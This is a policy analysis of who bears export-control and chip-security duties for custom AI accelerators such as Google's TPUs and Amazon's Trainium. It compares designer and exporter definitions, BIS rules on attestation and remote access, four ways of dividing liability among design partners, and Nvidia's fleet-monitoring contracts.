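BIS wrote its earlier guidance for a simpler product. *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that an exporter who doesn't know a chip's performance density can authorise BIS to contact the "designer/manufacturer". If a package contains dies from several companies, BIS would need to contact the company that knows how the dies fit together.

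The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar argument about packaging when it asked BIS not to accept transistor counts from companies that only test chips. In practice, it said, only the company that packages the dies can check the total. Applied to design, that reasoning favours treating the company that decides which dies go into the package as the designer. For Trainium4 this is Amazon, even if Alchip works out the details.

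A BIS rule for mixed packages could also be adapted. BIS's controls on high-bandwidth memory don't apply to a package that combines memory with logic if the package's dominant function is processing. By analogy, the designer of a package would be the company that designed the dies for its dominant function. Amazon would then be the designer of Trainium4, since Nvidia's chiplet mostly moves data, and Google would be the designer of a TPU with a MediaTek input-output die. This is an inference, because BIS wrote the rule to decide which control applies, not which company is responsible.

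A chiplet could still be useful for governance. The dies in a package are hard to separate, so a location check on any one of them would locate the rest. If Nvidia's chiplet had a protected key and a way to answer messages, Nvidia might be able to check the location of Amazon's processor. Public descriptions of the chiplet don't establish that it has either. Amazon would also need to let the messages through, and it might not want a competitor to know where its servers are.

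### New partners and work brought in-house

Under the layout test, the designer can change with every generation. Marvell probably laid out Trainium2 and Alchip laid out Trainium3, so Marvell would remain responsible for more than a million Trainium2 chips after losing the Trainium3 contract. If officials asked for a firmware fix in 2028, Marvell would have to rely on Amazon to write and install it. Amazon would be responsible for both generations under the architecture test, and it would still have the firmware and the servers.

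Responsibility could even change within a chip generation. A hyperscaler might hire one partner for the first tape-out and another for a revised version with a few new masks. Under the layout test, chips that carry the same name and run the same software would then have different designers. An inspector would need a record of which serial numbers came from which set of masks to tell them apart.

Bringing the layout in-house removes most of the disagreement. If Google did its own physical design and ordered its own wafers, it would be the designer of the compute die under all four tests. Bajarin expects the partners with the broadest roles to face the most pressure as customers take work in-house over the next two to three generations. Broadcom has the broadest role. Bajarin sees the same trend at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, though each is choosing different parts of the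 work to keep.

When a company takes back only part of the design work, it can be harder for a while to tell who the designer is. The layout test gives a clear answer for Ironwood but not for the TPUs made with MediaTek. Google reportedly controls more of the design of those later chips, but outsiders know less about who completed it.

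## When the duty falls on the seller, exporter or operator

If someone ships Ironwood servers to a data centre in Singapore, officials can identify the sender without deciding whether Google or Broadcom designed the chips. A duty triggered by the shipment therefore avoids the question on which the four tests of "designer" disagree. The Chip Security Act's main duty is triggered this way, since it covers products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

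The sender may still be unable to supply the feature. A server maker, for example, can't put a protected key into a finished TPU or sign Google's firmware. But it can refuse to ship until Google confirms that the chip will respond to location checks, and can write that condition into its contract. The companies would still have to agree on who builds what, but BIS would know whom to pursue if nobody built the feature.

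### Who counts as the exporter

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export mainly as a shipment out of the United States. Shipments between foreign countries fall under *§ 734.14 Reexport*, and a change of use or user within a foreign country falls under *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*. For exports, *§ 758.3 Responsibilities of parties to the transaction* makes "the U.S. principal party in interest" the exporter. That has generally meant the seller, according to a 2000 rule in the Federal Register, which was meant to ensure that some party was clearly responsible for every transaction. A foreign buyer can take over the licensing work by agreeing to do so in writing, and its US agent then becomes the exporter. Hiring a freight forwarder doesn't by itself relieve anyone of responsibility.

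This definition may never apply to a chip made in Taiwan. Suppose TSMC makes a TPU there, a contractor in Mexico builds it into a server, and Google installs the server in Finland. The chip has never been in the United States, but it is subject to the EAR through the foreign direct product rule, and the shipments to Mexico and Finland are both re-exports. Broadcom is probably responsible for the first if it delivers finished chips to Mexico under a turnkey contract. The contractor or Google could be responsible for the second, depending on who arranges delivery. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* addresses whoever wishes to re-export an item, without specifying whether that is the seller, the carrier or the owner.

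There is some uncertainty here too, but the delivery terms for each shipment should usually resolve it. The companies can also change those terms to make the best-placed company responsible. If the contractor worked in Texas instead of Mexico, the second journey would be an export, and Google would probably be the exporter, since no other American company would be selling to a foreign buyer.

Selling a chip without moving it is not an export or re-export, because under those definitions a change of ownership is enough only for spacecraft. If Google sold its Finnish servers to an investment fund and rented them back, the sale would probably not trigger the Act, because the use and the user would stay the same. Selling them to a Finnish university would be an in-country transfer, because the user would change.

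### Chips that the hyperscaler keeps

Custom chips can reach users abroad in four main ways. In the simplest, a hyperscaler installs its chips in its own foreign data centre and uses them for its own products, as Meta might with MTIA. A server maker may ship the machines, but the hyperscaler receives them, runs them and decides when to scrap them.

A hyperscaler can also rent the same machines to customers, who use them over the internet. Anthropic is the largest known example for TPUs. It was to rent about 600,000 of the first million TPUs it agreed to use through Google Cloud, according to Patel and colleagues, who valued that part of the deal at $42 billion. The rented chips stay in Google's data centres, and Google presumably still owns them.

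Anthropic has since committed to much more. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. The figures don't separate custom chips from Nvidia's, but they show that the largest outside user of custom chips still rents on an enormous scale.

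### Chips that someone else runs

In the other two routes, the hyperscaler does not keep the chips in its own data centres. In the first, it sells them to another company or places them in that company's data centre. In the second, its design partner sells complete systems to the end customer. The design partner's role is new and matters most for deciding who is responsible, because the company that draws the layout also becomes the seller.

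Patel and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Broadcom would sell the remaining 400,000 of Anthropic's first million TPUs directly to Anthropic, as finished racks worth about $10 billion, or about $25,000 per chip including its share of the rack. Anthropic planned to install them in its own facilities. Fluidstack, a company that runs AI servers for others, would handle cabling, testing and hands-on maintenance, while TeraWulf and Cipher Mining would supply the data-centre infrastructure.

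Google backs this kind of arrangement by promising to step in if Fluidstack can't pay its data-centre rent, according to Patel and colleagues. Google needs this workaround because its own contracts with new data-centre suppliers can take up to three years to sign. TPUs may therefore end up in a building that Google neither owns nor operates, even though it owns their architecture.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a second agreement, with both Google and Broadcom, for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom said it would supply about 3.5 gigawatts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*, this is in addition to the one gigawatt due in 2026. "Capacity" could mean machines that Anthropic buys, leases or uses as a cloud customer.

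Later documents suggest that Anthropic leases the chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, writes that the notes pay Anthropic's chip rent and that their interest compounds instead of being due in cash. Broadcom's June filing describes five-year leases of Broadcom-designed racks to "a customer", with the investment firm Apollo as a partner. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, identifies the customer as Anthropic, which fits Rijo's account.

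Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic seems to own these racks once the lease begins. Forkast reports that Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone set up special-purpose companies that buy the TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the same structure for a debt deal of roughly $36 billion. In both accounts, Broadcom supports the chips' residual value, covering some of the lenders' losses if the used chips are worth too little. Forkast and Augment are weaker sources than the filed contracts, but all these accounts agree that Anthropic leases the chips.

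A duty on "the owner" would fall on a finance company that probably employs no chip engineers. A duty on "the seller" would fall on Broadcom, although Google would probably still sign the firmware. Because the Act covers computers as well as chips, Broadcom could even count as the designer of the rack, and Google as the designer of the TPUs inside it.

The table summarises the deals, using the same letters as the earlier tables. Public sources don't show whether the leases include the 400,000 chips in the first deal.

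| Deal | Supplier | Holder of title | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: about 600,000 TPUs through Google Cloud | Google (A) | Presumably Google | Google |
| Anthropic: about 400,000 TPUs in racks | Broadcom (A) | Anthropic, as planned in 2025 (A) | Anthropic, with Fluidstack on site (A) |
| Anthropic: leased racks | Broadcom (F) | Special-purpose companies (T) | Anthropic as lessee; companies on site missing |
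| Meta: TPUs | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Patel and colleagues called Meta a big TPU customer in 2025 and listed it with OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) as a possible source of further rentals or hardware sales. They gave no terms for Meta. If Meta bought TPUs and ran them in its own data centres, it would be operating chips designed by a competitor, and Google would have less control over them than over the TPUs it rents out.

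None of Anthropic's known TPU purchases or leases clearly involves an export. Augment lists sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, and The Next Web (2026) also places the capacity agreed in April in the United States. The Act wouldn't apply to chips there, but it could apply if they were sold abroad when the leases end. If a special-purpose company sold five-year-old racks from Texas to a cloud company in Malaysia, the seller would probably be the exporter, and the racks would need a chip security mechanism. Broadcom's guarantee gives it a financial interest in such resales.

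Anthropic may also run more of its machines itself. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Its minimum commitments to the three cloud companies come to a little under half of the $567 billion, so a lot of its hardware could be outside their data centres.

### Who could rely on attestations

The June 2026 text from the House Rules Committee would let a US-headquartered company attest that its chips are accounted for, if it continuously controls their operation, repair and disposal. Those chips wouldn't need a protected key, special firmware or a landmark server.

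Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could probably meet these conditions for chips in their own foreign data centres. Renting the chips out shouldn't disqualify them, because cloud customers never handle the hardware. The Act also wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States. So most custom chips probably wouldn't need on-chip features, at least while hyperscalers run most of them. This is an inference from who operates the known fleets, because there is no public count of how many custom chips are abroad.

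Commerce may set different requirements for different companies, and it might decide that a hyperscaler's attestation isn't enough in a country with a high risk of smuggling. The amendment also lets Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips in any way it considers appropriate, so it could send inspectors to check an attestation.

Meeting the conditions would take some work even for a careful company. If Amazon had 100,000 Trainium chips in Ireland and 1% failed each year, it would have to account for 1,000 chips a year that leave their racks. An outside company can repair them only under Amazon's direct supervision. If engineers in Taiwan need to examine a failed chip, Amazon must supervise that work too, and sending the chip there is another re-export. The supervision wording covers only repair, so it is less clear whether Amazon could hire another company to run the servers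 or destroy old chips.

The attestation option is poorly suited to leased systems. If Anthropic put leased TPUs in a foreign data centre, it would control the work they did, but a contractor might run and repair them, and the special-purpose company would decide what happened to them after the lease. So Anthropic might not be able to certify all the conditions, even though it is headquartered in the United States. Certifying them would be much easier if it owned the chips and ran its own data centre.

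Forkast reports that Anthropic has a six-year agreement with Volta Infra for a site in Norway that uses Nvidia chips. If a foreign host ran TPUs at a similar site, it could attest only if Commerce found it reliable. The control conditions mention only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear whether a reliable foreign host would be exempt from them or unable to use the option at all.

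| Route abroad | Who controls the machines | Would an attestation work? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own use | Hyperscaler | Probably |
| Rental to customers | Hyperscaler | Probably |
| Sale to, or placement with, another company | Buyer or host | Only if a US company keeps control or Commerce accepts the host |
| Complete systems from the design partner | Customer, often with contractors | Only if the customer qualifies and also controls repair and disposal |

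On-chip features are therefore needed most in the last two routes, where the hyperscaler has given up the machines. But the test house writes keys into chips before they go into servers, when the companies may not yet know where each chip will end up. This gives a hyperscaler another reason to have keys written into all its chips, even those it could cover with an attestation.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

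An attestation can show that a hyperscaler still has its chips, but not who is using them. A Chinese company could rent TPUs in Singapore without moving any hardware. BIS used to treat such rentals as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The November rule narrows that position considerably. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips.

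The rule still controls the chips, not the rental service. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), added up across the data centre. Since one Ironwood has a TPP of 36,912, the limit is 325 chips, a small fraction of the 9,216 that Google can connect into one machine. For Trainium3, the limit is just under 600.

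Data centres that share resources and balance work between them count as one, so a cloud company can't stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, are exempt.

The rule applies to the sender at first, but it can later apply to the operator. If a foreign data centre starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, the change in use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the chips don't move. BIS then requires the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale.

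For TPUs that Google runs abroad and rents out, Google would have to watch for Chinese customers. If Broadcom sold TPU racks to a foreign cloud company, Broadcom might need a licence if it knew about a Chinese customer when it made the sale, and the cloud company would be responsible for later changes. If the racks were leased, the special-purpose company could own them without knowing who was using them. The wording "owner, operator … or other party" could then leave several companies disputing which of them had made the transfer.

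Companies that were already providing these services have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so BIS might still revise it.

The rule also distinguishes between American and foreign operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where advanced AI chips now generally need a licence. As with attestations, where the recipient is headquartered matters more than who designed the chip. Google can receive TPUs at its own data centre in Singapore without a licence, provided the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports the shipment, but a Singaporean cloud company buying the same TPUs would need one.

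None of this requires a governance feature. BIS expects data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, and a cloud company's records will often show how many chips each customer rents. Usage reporting from the chips could help officials check those records, but it wouldn't reveal that a customer was a front for somebody else. A Chinese company could also rent 300 Ironwoods from each of several unconnected data centres without any of them reaching the threshold. That is difficult while Google hosts most TPUs, but it would become easier if more companies bought them.

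The rule probably doesn't cover TPUs that go from Taiwan to Iowa and stay there, because nobody exports, re-exports or transfers them within a foreign country. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent computing power in the United States that it couldn't rent from the same hyperscaler in Singapore.

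## Ways to assign responsibility among several companies

Google could attest that it still has all its TPUs in Singapore without any help from Broadcom. A protected key inside each chip is harder, because several companies have to do their part before it works. A law that required such a feature could divide the responsibility in four ways:

- One accountable company: the law names one company, which has to secure its partners' help by contract.
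- Joint liability: a regulator can hold any of several companies liable for the whole failure.
- Separate duties: each company is responsible for the stage of the work that it does.
- Signed statements: each company signs a statement about its work and passes it on, so that the finished chip comes with a complete record.

| Scheme | What a regulator could check | Confidential data that has to move | Easiest way to escape |
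|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable company | The finished feature, plus that company's contracts and records | Partners' test records and security details, to the accountable company | Put a small subsidiary in the accountable role |
| Joint liability | The finished feature | Little at first; a lot if the companies dispute who was at fault | Keep few assets in the company that is liable |
| Separate duties | Each company's own work, on its own premises | Each company's records, to the regulator only | Move a task to a company that the rules don't cover |
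| Signed statements | Signatures, and whether the records match at each handover | File fingerprints and chip lists, but no design files | Sign through a front company, or word the statement narrowly |

### One accountable company

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU and puts most of the duties on the manufacturer. The manufacturer is the company that markets a product under its own name or trademark, whether it develops or makes the product itself or has somebody else design, develop or make it. If Amazon sold Trainium servers in Germany under its own name, it would be responsible for the security of the chips inside them, even though Alchip did the layout.

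The manufacturer must take care that components from other companies don't weaken the product's security. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell the component's maker, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it develops. It must keep handling flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. National authorities can require it to hand over everything needed to show that the product complies.

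Making one company accountable is convenient for a regulator, but that company can hand over only what its partners have given it. Google might need Broadcom's records of how testers wrote keys into a TPU, and perhaps details of the circuits around the key storage. Broadcom also works for Meta and OpenAI, and wouldn't want Google to see circuits that it reuses for them. An independent laboratory could examine the circuits under a confidentiality agreement and report only the result. Google would have to get Broadcom to agree to this before design work began, while Google could still threaten to choose another partner.

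The EU's definition has a serious gap for custom chips, because the Act covers only products supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. IBF Solutions, a consultancy that summarised the European Commission's answers to common questions, writes that a company doesn't place a product on the market if it makes the product exclusively for its own use. Amazon's chips in its own Irish data centre would probably fall outside the Act for that reason, though this is uncertain because Amazon buys the Anita version of Trainium3 from Alchip, which is a commercial sale. If Congress copied the definition without dropping the condition that products be supplied on the market, it would miss most custom chips.

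The Act also has a different purpose from governance features, which let an outsider check on a product's user. The Act protects users, who have good reason to complain if a product is insecure. When a hyperscaler is both manufacturer and user, neither it nor its partners have much reason to report a weak feature, so a regulator would have to test the chips itself.

Authorities have little experience of applying the definition so far. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. OSADL, a German association for open-source software in industry, pointed out in September 2025 that the Act doesn't distinguish an independent contractor from one that adds capacity to the client's own development team. In chip design, GUC is more like an independent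 contractor when it develops a chip from a short specification, and more like extra staff when it lays out a customer's finished code. The Commission published guidance on the Act's scope in July 2026, so the position may now be clearer.

It would be useful for a US law to borrow the part of the EU's definition that counts remote data processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. Similar wording would make the accountable company responsible for the landmark servers in a location check as well as for the chip. It wouldn't cover servers that an independent body developed and ran, an arrangement close to the one CSET prefers.

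A hyperscaler might try to avoid responsibility by having a small subsidiary own the trademark and market the chips. Since a parent company usually isn't liable for its subsidiary's obligations, the only responsible company could then be one with very little money. Congress could prevent this by assigning responsibility to the company that controls the chip's firmware, or by making the parent guarantee the subsidiary's obligations.

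### Joint liability

Under joint liability, a regulator would not have to work out which company made the mistake. If the location check on a TPU failed, the regulator could demand the full penalty from either Google or Broadcom, and the two companies would decide between themselves how to divide it. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies this principle to compensation when more than one company is liable for the same damage.

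US export law has a narrower version of joint liability. The Export Control Reform Act makes it illegal to cause or aid another company's violation, so the Bureau of Industry and Security can sometimes pursue two companies over one shipment, but it has to show that each contributed. Under full joint liability, it would only have to show that the governance feature failed and that both companies belonged to the responsible group.

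Holding the companies liable as a group would settle disputes that BIS's foundry rule leaves open, where each company says the other was the designer. But the law would have to define the group. Google and Broadcom would clearly belong to it for most TPUs, while a circuit supplier such as Synopsys might not. A supplier that earned a small licence fee per chip could hardly accept liability for a whole data centre, so it would probably raise its price or refuse to supply the circuits.

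Companies that are liable for each other's mistakes also have a strong reason to inspect each other's work. Alchip would want to see Amazon's firmware, since a bug there could cost Alchip more than it earned from the chip. Amazon would want access to the test line. If the governance feature failed anyway, the companies would reveal still more design data while arguing over who should pay, possibly in court.

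Product liability is only a loose analogy because it mainly aims to compensate injured people, and money is a reasonable remedy for many of their losses. A payment from Google or Broadcom doesn't bring back a chip that has reached China undetected, so joint liability for governance features would be useful mainly as a deterrent. A design partner could weaken that deterrent by setting up a separate subsidiary for each customer's chip and keeping little money in it. The regulator would then collect mostly from the hyperscaler, much as if the law had named the hyperscaler alone.

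### Separate duties for each stage

US rules for medical devices give each company duties for its own part of the work. The *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) defines a manufacturer as anyone who designs, manufactures, fabricates, assembles or processes a finished device. This explicitly includes companies that sterilise devices under contract and specification developers, which typically decide what a device should be and have other companies make it. A company that does only some of the regulated work must meet only the requirements for that work.

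If a company fails to meet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) quality rules for medical devices, the device legally counts as "adulterated", and FDA can act against both the device and whoever was responsible for the failure. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) rewrote these rules around the international standard ISO 13485 but kept their scope. Under that standard, a company that outsources a process, such as a specification developer that hires a manufacturer, remains responsible for that process and needs a written quality agreement with the contractor.

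Under this model, Amazon would be responsible for specifying protected key storage in Trainium3, Alchip for placing it in the layout, and the test house for writing the keys. BIS could inspect each company's records at that company's premises, so Alchip wouldn't have to show its layout methods to Amazon. The medical rules also let companies mark records as confidential, which helps the FDA decide what it may make public.

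But the medical rules don't apply to companies that make only components. The FDA only encourages those companies to consider the rules. In a custom chip, the protected key might be in a licensed circuit block or on a partner's input-output die, and both look very much like components. A rule for chips would need to cover any supplier whose part holds keys or checks firmware. It would also be harder to enforce. US officials can refuse to admit an adulterated medical device at the border, but chips that go from Taiwan to Ireland never reach US customs, so BIS would have to rely on penalties and its power to deny licences.

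Traceability rules for devices carry over better to chips. Device makers must assign identifiers to their products and include them in records of complaints and repairs. If chip companies recorded, for each serial number, which firms laid out the chip, tested it and wrote its keys, an inspector would know whom to question even after the hyperscaler had changed partners.

Even with separate duties, every company could do its own job and the feature could still fail. For example, Amazon might specify that each chip must have a key but not that the key must be unique, and the test house might write the same key to all of them. Both companies could claim to have met their duties.

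Carmakers deal with this problem through ISO 26262, a voluntary international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. When a carmaker and a supplier share development work, the standard requires a development interface agreement that sets out who will carry out each safety task, which documents they will exchange and who manages safety at each company. A supplier can also develop a part before it has a customer if it writes down its assumptions about how the part will be used. The customer must then check that those assumptions hold.

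A similar agreement for a custom chip could name a company for each security task, such as choosing the key storage, checking the layout for exposed wires, deleting the test house's copies of keys and cancelling any key that leaks. BIS could then spot a missing task by reading the agreement, without seeing the design. Written assumptions would suit licensed circuits particularly well, because Synopsys could state what protection its block needs from the rest of the chip.

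The analogy is weaker on incentives. A carmaker wants its brakes to work and usually has to organise the recall if they don't. A hyperscaler might be content with a weak governance feature, and could give a difficult task to a partner that lacks the means to do it. BIS would therefore have to set the list of tasks itself and reject unrealistic ways of dividing them. It would also have to watch for companies moving tasks outside the regulated stages. For example, if the rules covered test houses but not server makers, a company could avoid them by having the server maker write the keys.

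### A chain of signed statements

Signed statements let a regulator follow a chip's development without collecting the design. Each company computes a fingerprint of the file it received and of the file it delivered. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it reveals almost nothing about the contents. For Anita, the chain might work like this:

1. Amazon signs the fingerprint of its frozen RTL.
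2. Alchip signs a statement that it worked from RTL with that fingerprint, and adds the fingerprint of its finished layout.
3. TSMC signs a statement that it made the masks from that layout, and lists the wafers it produced.
4. The test house signs a list of the finished chips, with each chip's public key.
5. Amazon signs the fingerprint of the firmware that the chips will run.

Software developers already use this method. With in-toto, an open framework for securing software supply chains, a project's owner signs a plan listing the steps and who may carry out each one. A program later compares the signed records with the plan. BIS could check a chip's records the same way, and also compare the number of chips on the test house's list with the number Amazon installed.

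Matching fingerprints show that two companies handled the same file, but not that Alchip's layout faithfully implements Amazon's RTL or protects the key from physical attack. A laboratory could test both, but the companies would still have to give it their confidential design files.

The statements can also be false. BIS's foundry rule already relies on one such statement, in which a designer tells the foundry how powerful a chip is. If Sophgo had signed such a chain for the dies that ended up in Huawei's processors, every signature could have been genuine even if the statements were false. BIS could accept signatures only from companies it had vetted, and prescribe the wording so that no company could merely state that it had "followed the customer's instructions". It would also need a rule on who is liable for a false or missing statement, since the records are only evidence. The simplest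 rule would make each signer liable for its own statement and require one accountable company to collect its partners' statements.

### Nvidia's fleet software and what contracts can do

A company can also impose governance conditions by contract when no law requires them, as Nvidia did in late 2026. Nvidia had described its fleet-monitoring service as optional in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to register with the service, Fleet Intelligence, to become official Nvidia partners. The next day, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported another condition for foreign cloud companies, a threshold of 51% non-Chinese revenue.

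On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it was extending the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States to support BIS audits. By then, the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and Nvidia said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

The customer installs a small program on each server, according to Nvidia's technical description. The program, whose source code is public, can read data from the processors but can't change the server's settings. Each processor signs measurements of its firmware with a certificate based on Nvidia's root of trust. An Nvidia service compares these measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. This system is a working example of signed statements, although it covers only the last part of the chain, from the firmware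 to the running chip.

The signed check works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can't verify it in this way. The technical description groups machines by the location under which the customer enrolled them, and doesn't explain how Nvidia would detect a false location. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Nvidia couldn't use the software to switch off a processor even if it found that the processor had reached China.

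Requiring the program is useful even though a smuggler would presumably not install it. Nvidia can notice when processors it sold to a cloud company never appear in the service or stop reporting, which gives its staff a reason to visit the site.

Customers accept such terms because they want the chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American hardware company that sells in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new US rules would slow business with honest customers, but said his company would adopt the software if promising to do so helped get approval.

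Contracts can take effect within weeks, and they bind foreign companies that agree to them. They also work without anyone having to settle who designed a chip. But Nvidia chose these terms and can relax them. It announced the requirement the week its chief executive was due to testify to Congress, so political pressure probably played a part. If a customer removed the program, Nvidia's main sanction would be to stop selling to it, which would cost Nvidia money. BIS isn't a party to the contract and can't enforce it, and the terms don't bind a later buyer unless the contract requires the first buyer to pass them on.

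For custom chips, a hyperscaler would need contracts with its partners as well as its customers, and its bargaining power varies by partner. Amazon could replace Alchip more easily than Google could replace Broadcom, but Amazon would have little bargaining power with Nvidia if it used Nvidia's chiplet in Trainium4. When Broadcom supplies TPU racks directly to a customer, Google may not be a party to the sale and would then have to persuade Broadcom to include any monitoring terms.

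A law could strengthen these contracts by requiring certain clauses. The design partner might have to provide its test records, let BIS inspect the test line, and hand over any keys it holds if it loses the next contract or goes bankrupt. Buyers might have to pass monitoring terms on to anyone they resell to. BIS could check for these clauses before the first chip shipped. This would make it much more realistic to hold one company accountable for its partners' work.

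### One chip under all four schemes

Anita is a good test case because Amazon's engineers design it in the United States, while Alchip, a Taiwanese company, completes the layout and buys the parts from TSMC. Suppose Amazon installs 10,000 of these chips, priced at $5,000 each, in its own data centre in Ireland. The shipment from Taiwan is a re-export, so the Chip Security Act would cover it if Congress passes the Act. Suppose also that the Commerce Department requires location checks for these chips instead of accepting an attestation.

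The feature then fails because a faulty test program, run on Alchip's instructions, has given the same key to whole groups of chips. If someone stole one, another chip in Ireland with the same key could respond in its place. Nobody can rewrite the fuses, so Amazon has to replace all 10,000 chips, which costs $50 million. BIS also imposes a $10 million penalty, though ECRA allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $100 million here. Alchip's contract requires it to compensate Amazon for Alchip's mistakes, up to $20 million. The price, the penalty and the contract terms are invented for the example.

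| Scheme | Amazon pays | Alchip pays |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon as the one accountable company | $40 million | $20 million |
| Joint liability | $30–40 million | $20–30 million |
| Separate duties | $30 million | $30 million |
| Signed statements that list every chip's key | Nothing | $2.5 million |

If Amazon is the accountable company, it pays the penalty and replaces the chips, then recovers $20 million from Alchip. If the companies have separate duties, BIS fines Alchip directly because writing the keys was Alchip's job, and Alchip still owes Amazon the $20 million. Under joint liability, the result depends on which company BIS asks for the penalty. If Alchip couldn't pay its share, Amazon would bear up to the full $60 million.

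Signed statements are much cheaper in this case because they catch the mistake early. The test house has to list each chip's public key, and a simple program finds the repeats in the first batch of 500 chips. Alchip pays for those 500, but there is no penalty because none has shipped. Amazon could run the same program under any of the schemes, but with signed statements the chips couldn't ship without that check. The statements wouldn't help if the layout had left the keys easy to extract, because the list would look normal.

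If nobody catches the fault in time, the contract's liability limit affects the bill more than the choice of scheme does. Without a limit, Alchip could owe Amazon the whole $60 million. Alchip would be unlikely to agree to that, since layout and turnkey firms can have margins in the teens. At a 15% margin, Alchip's gross profit on this order would be $7.5 million, and even the $20 million limit is well over twice that. Alchip would probably charge more for the chips or buy insurance, so Amazon would pay for part of the risk in advance.

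If the mistake is instead in Amazon's firmware, Amazon can correct it with an update, so the $10 million penalty is the main cost. Amazon pays the penalty if it is the accountable company or if each company has separate duties. Under joint liability, BIS could collect the penalty from Alchip, which may never have seen the firmware. Alchip would then lose more than its profit on the order unless it recovered the money from Amazon.

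EU law probably wouldn't affect any of this while Amazon uses the chips itself. If Amazon sold Trainium3 servers to a German company after 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act would make Amazon responsible for their security. Shared keys could well breach the Act's requirements, and Amazon might then have to fix, withdraw or recall the servers, whatever limit it had agreed with Alchip.
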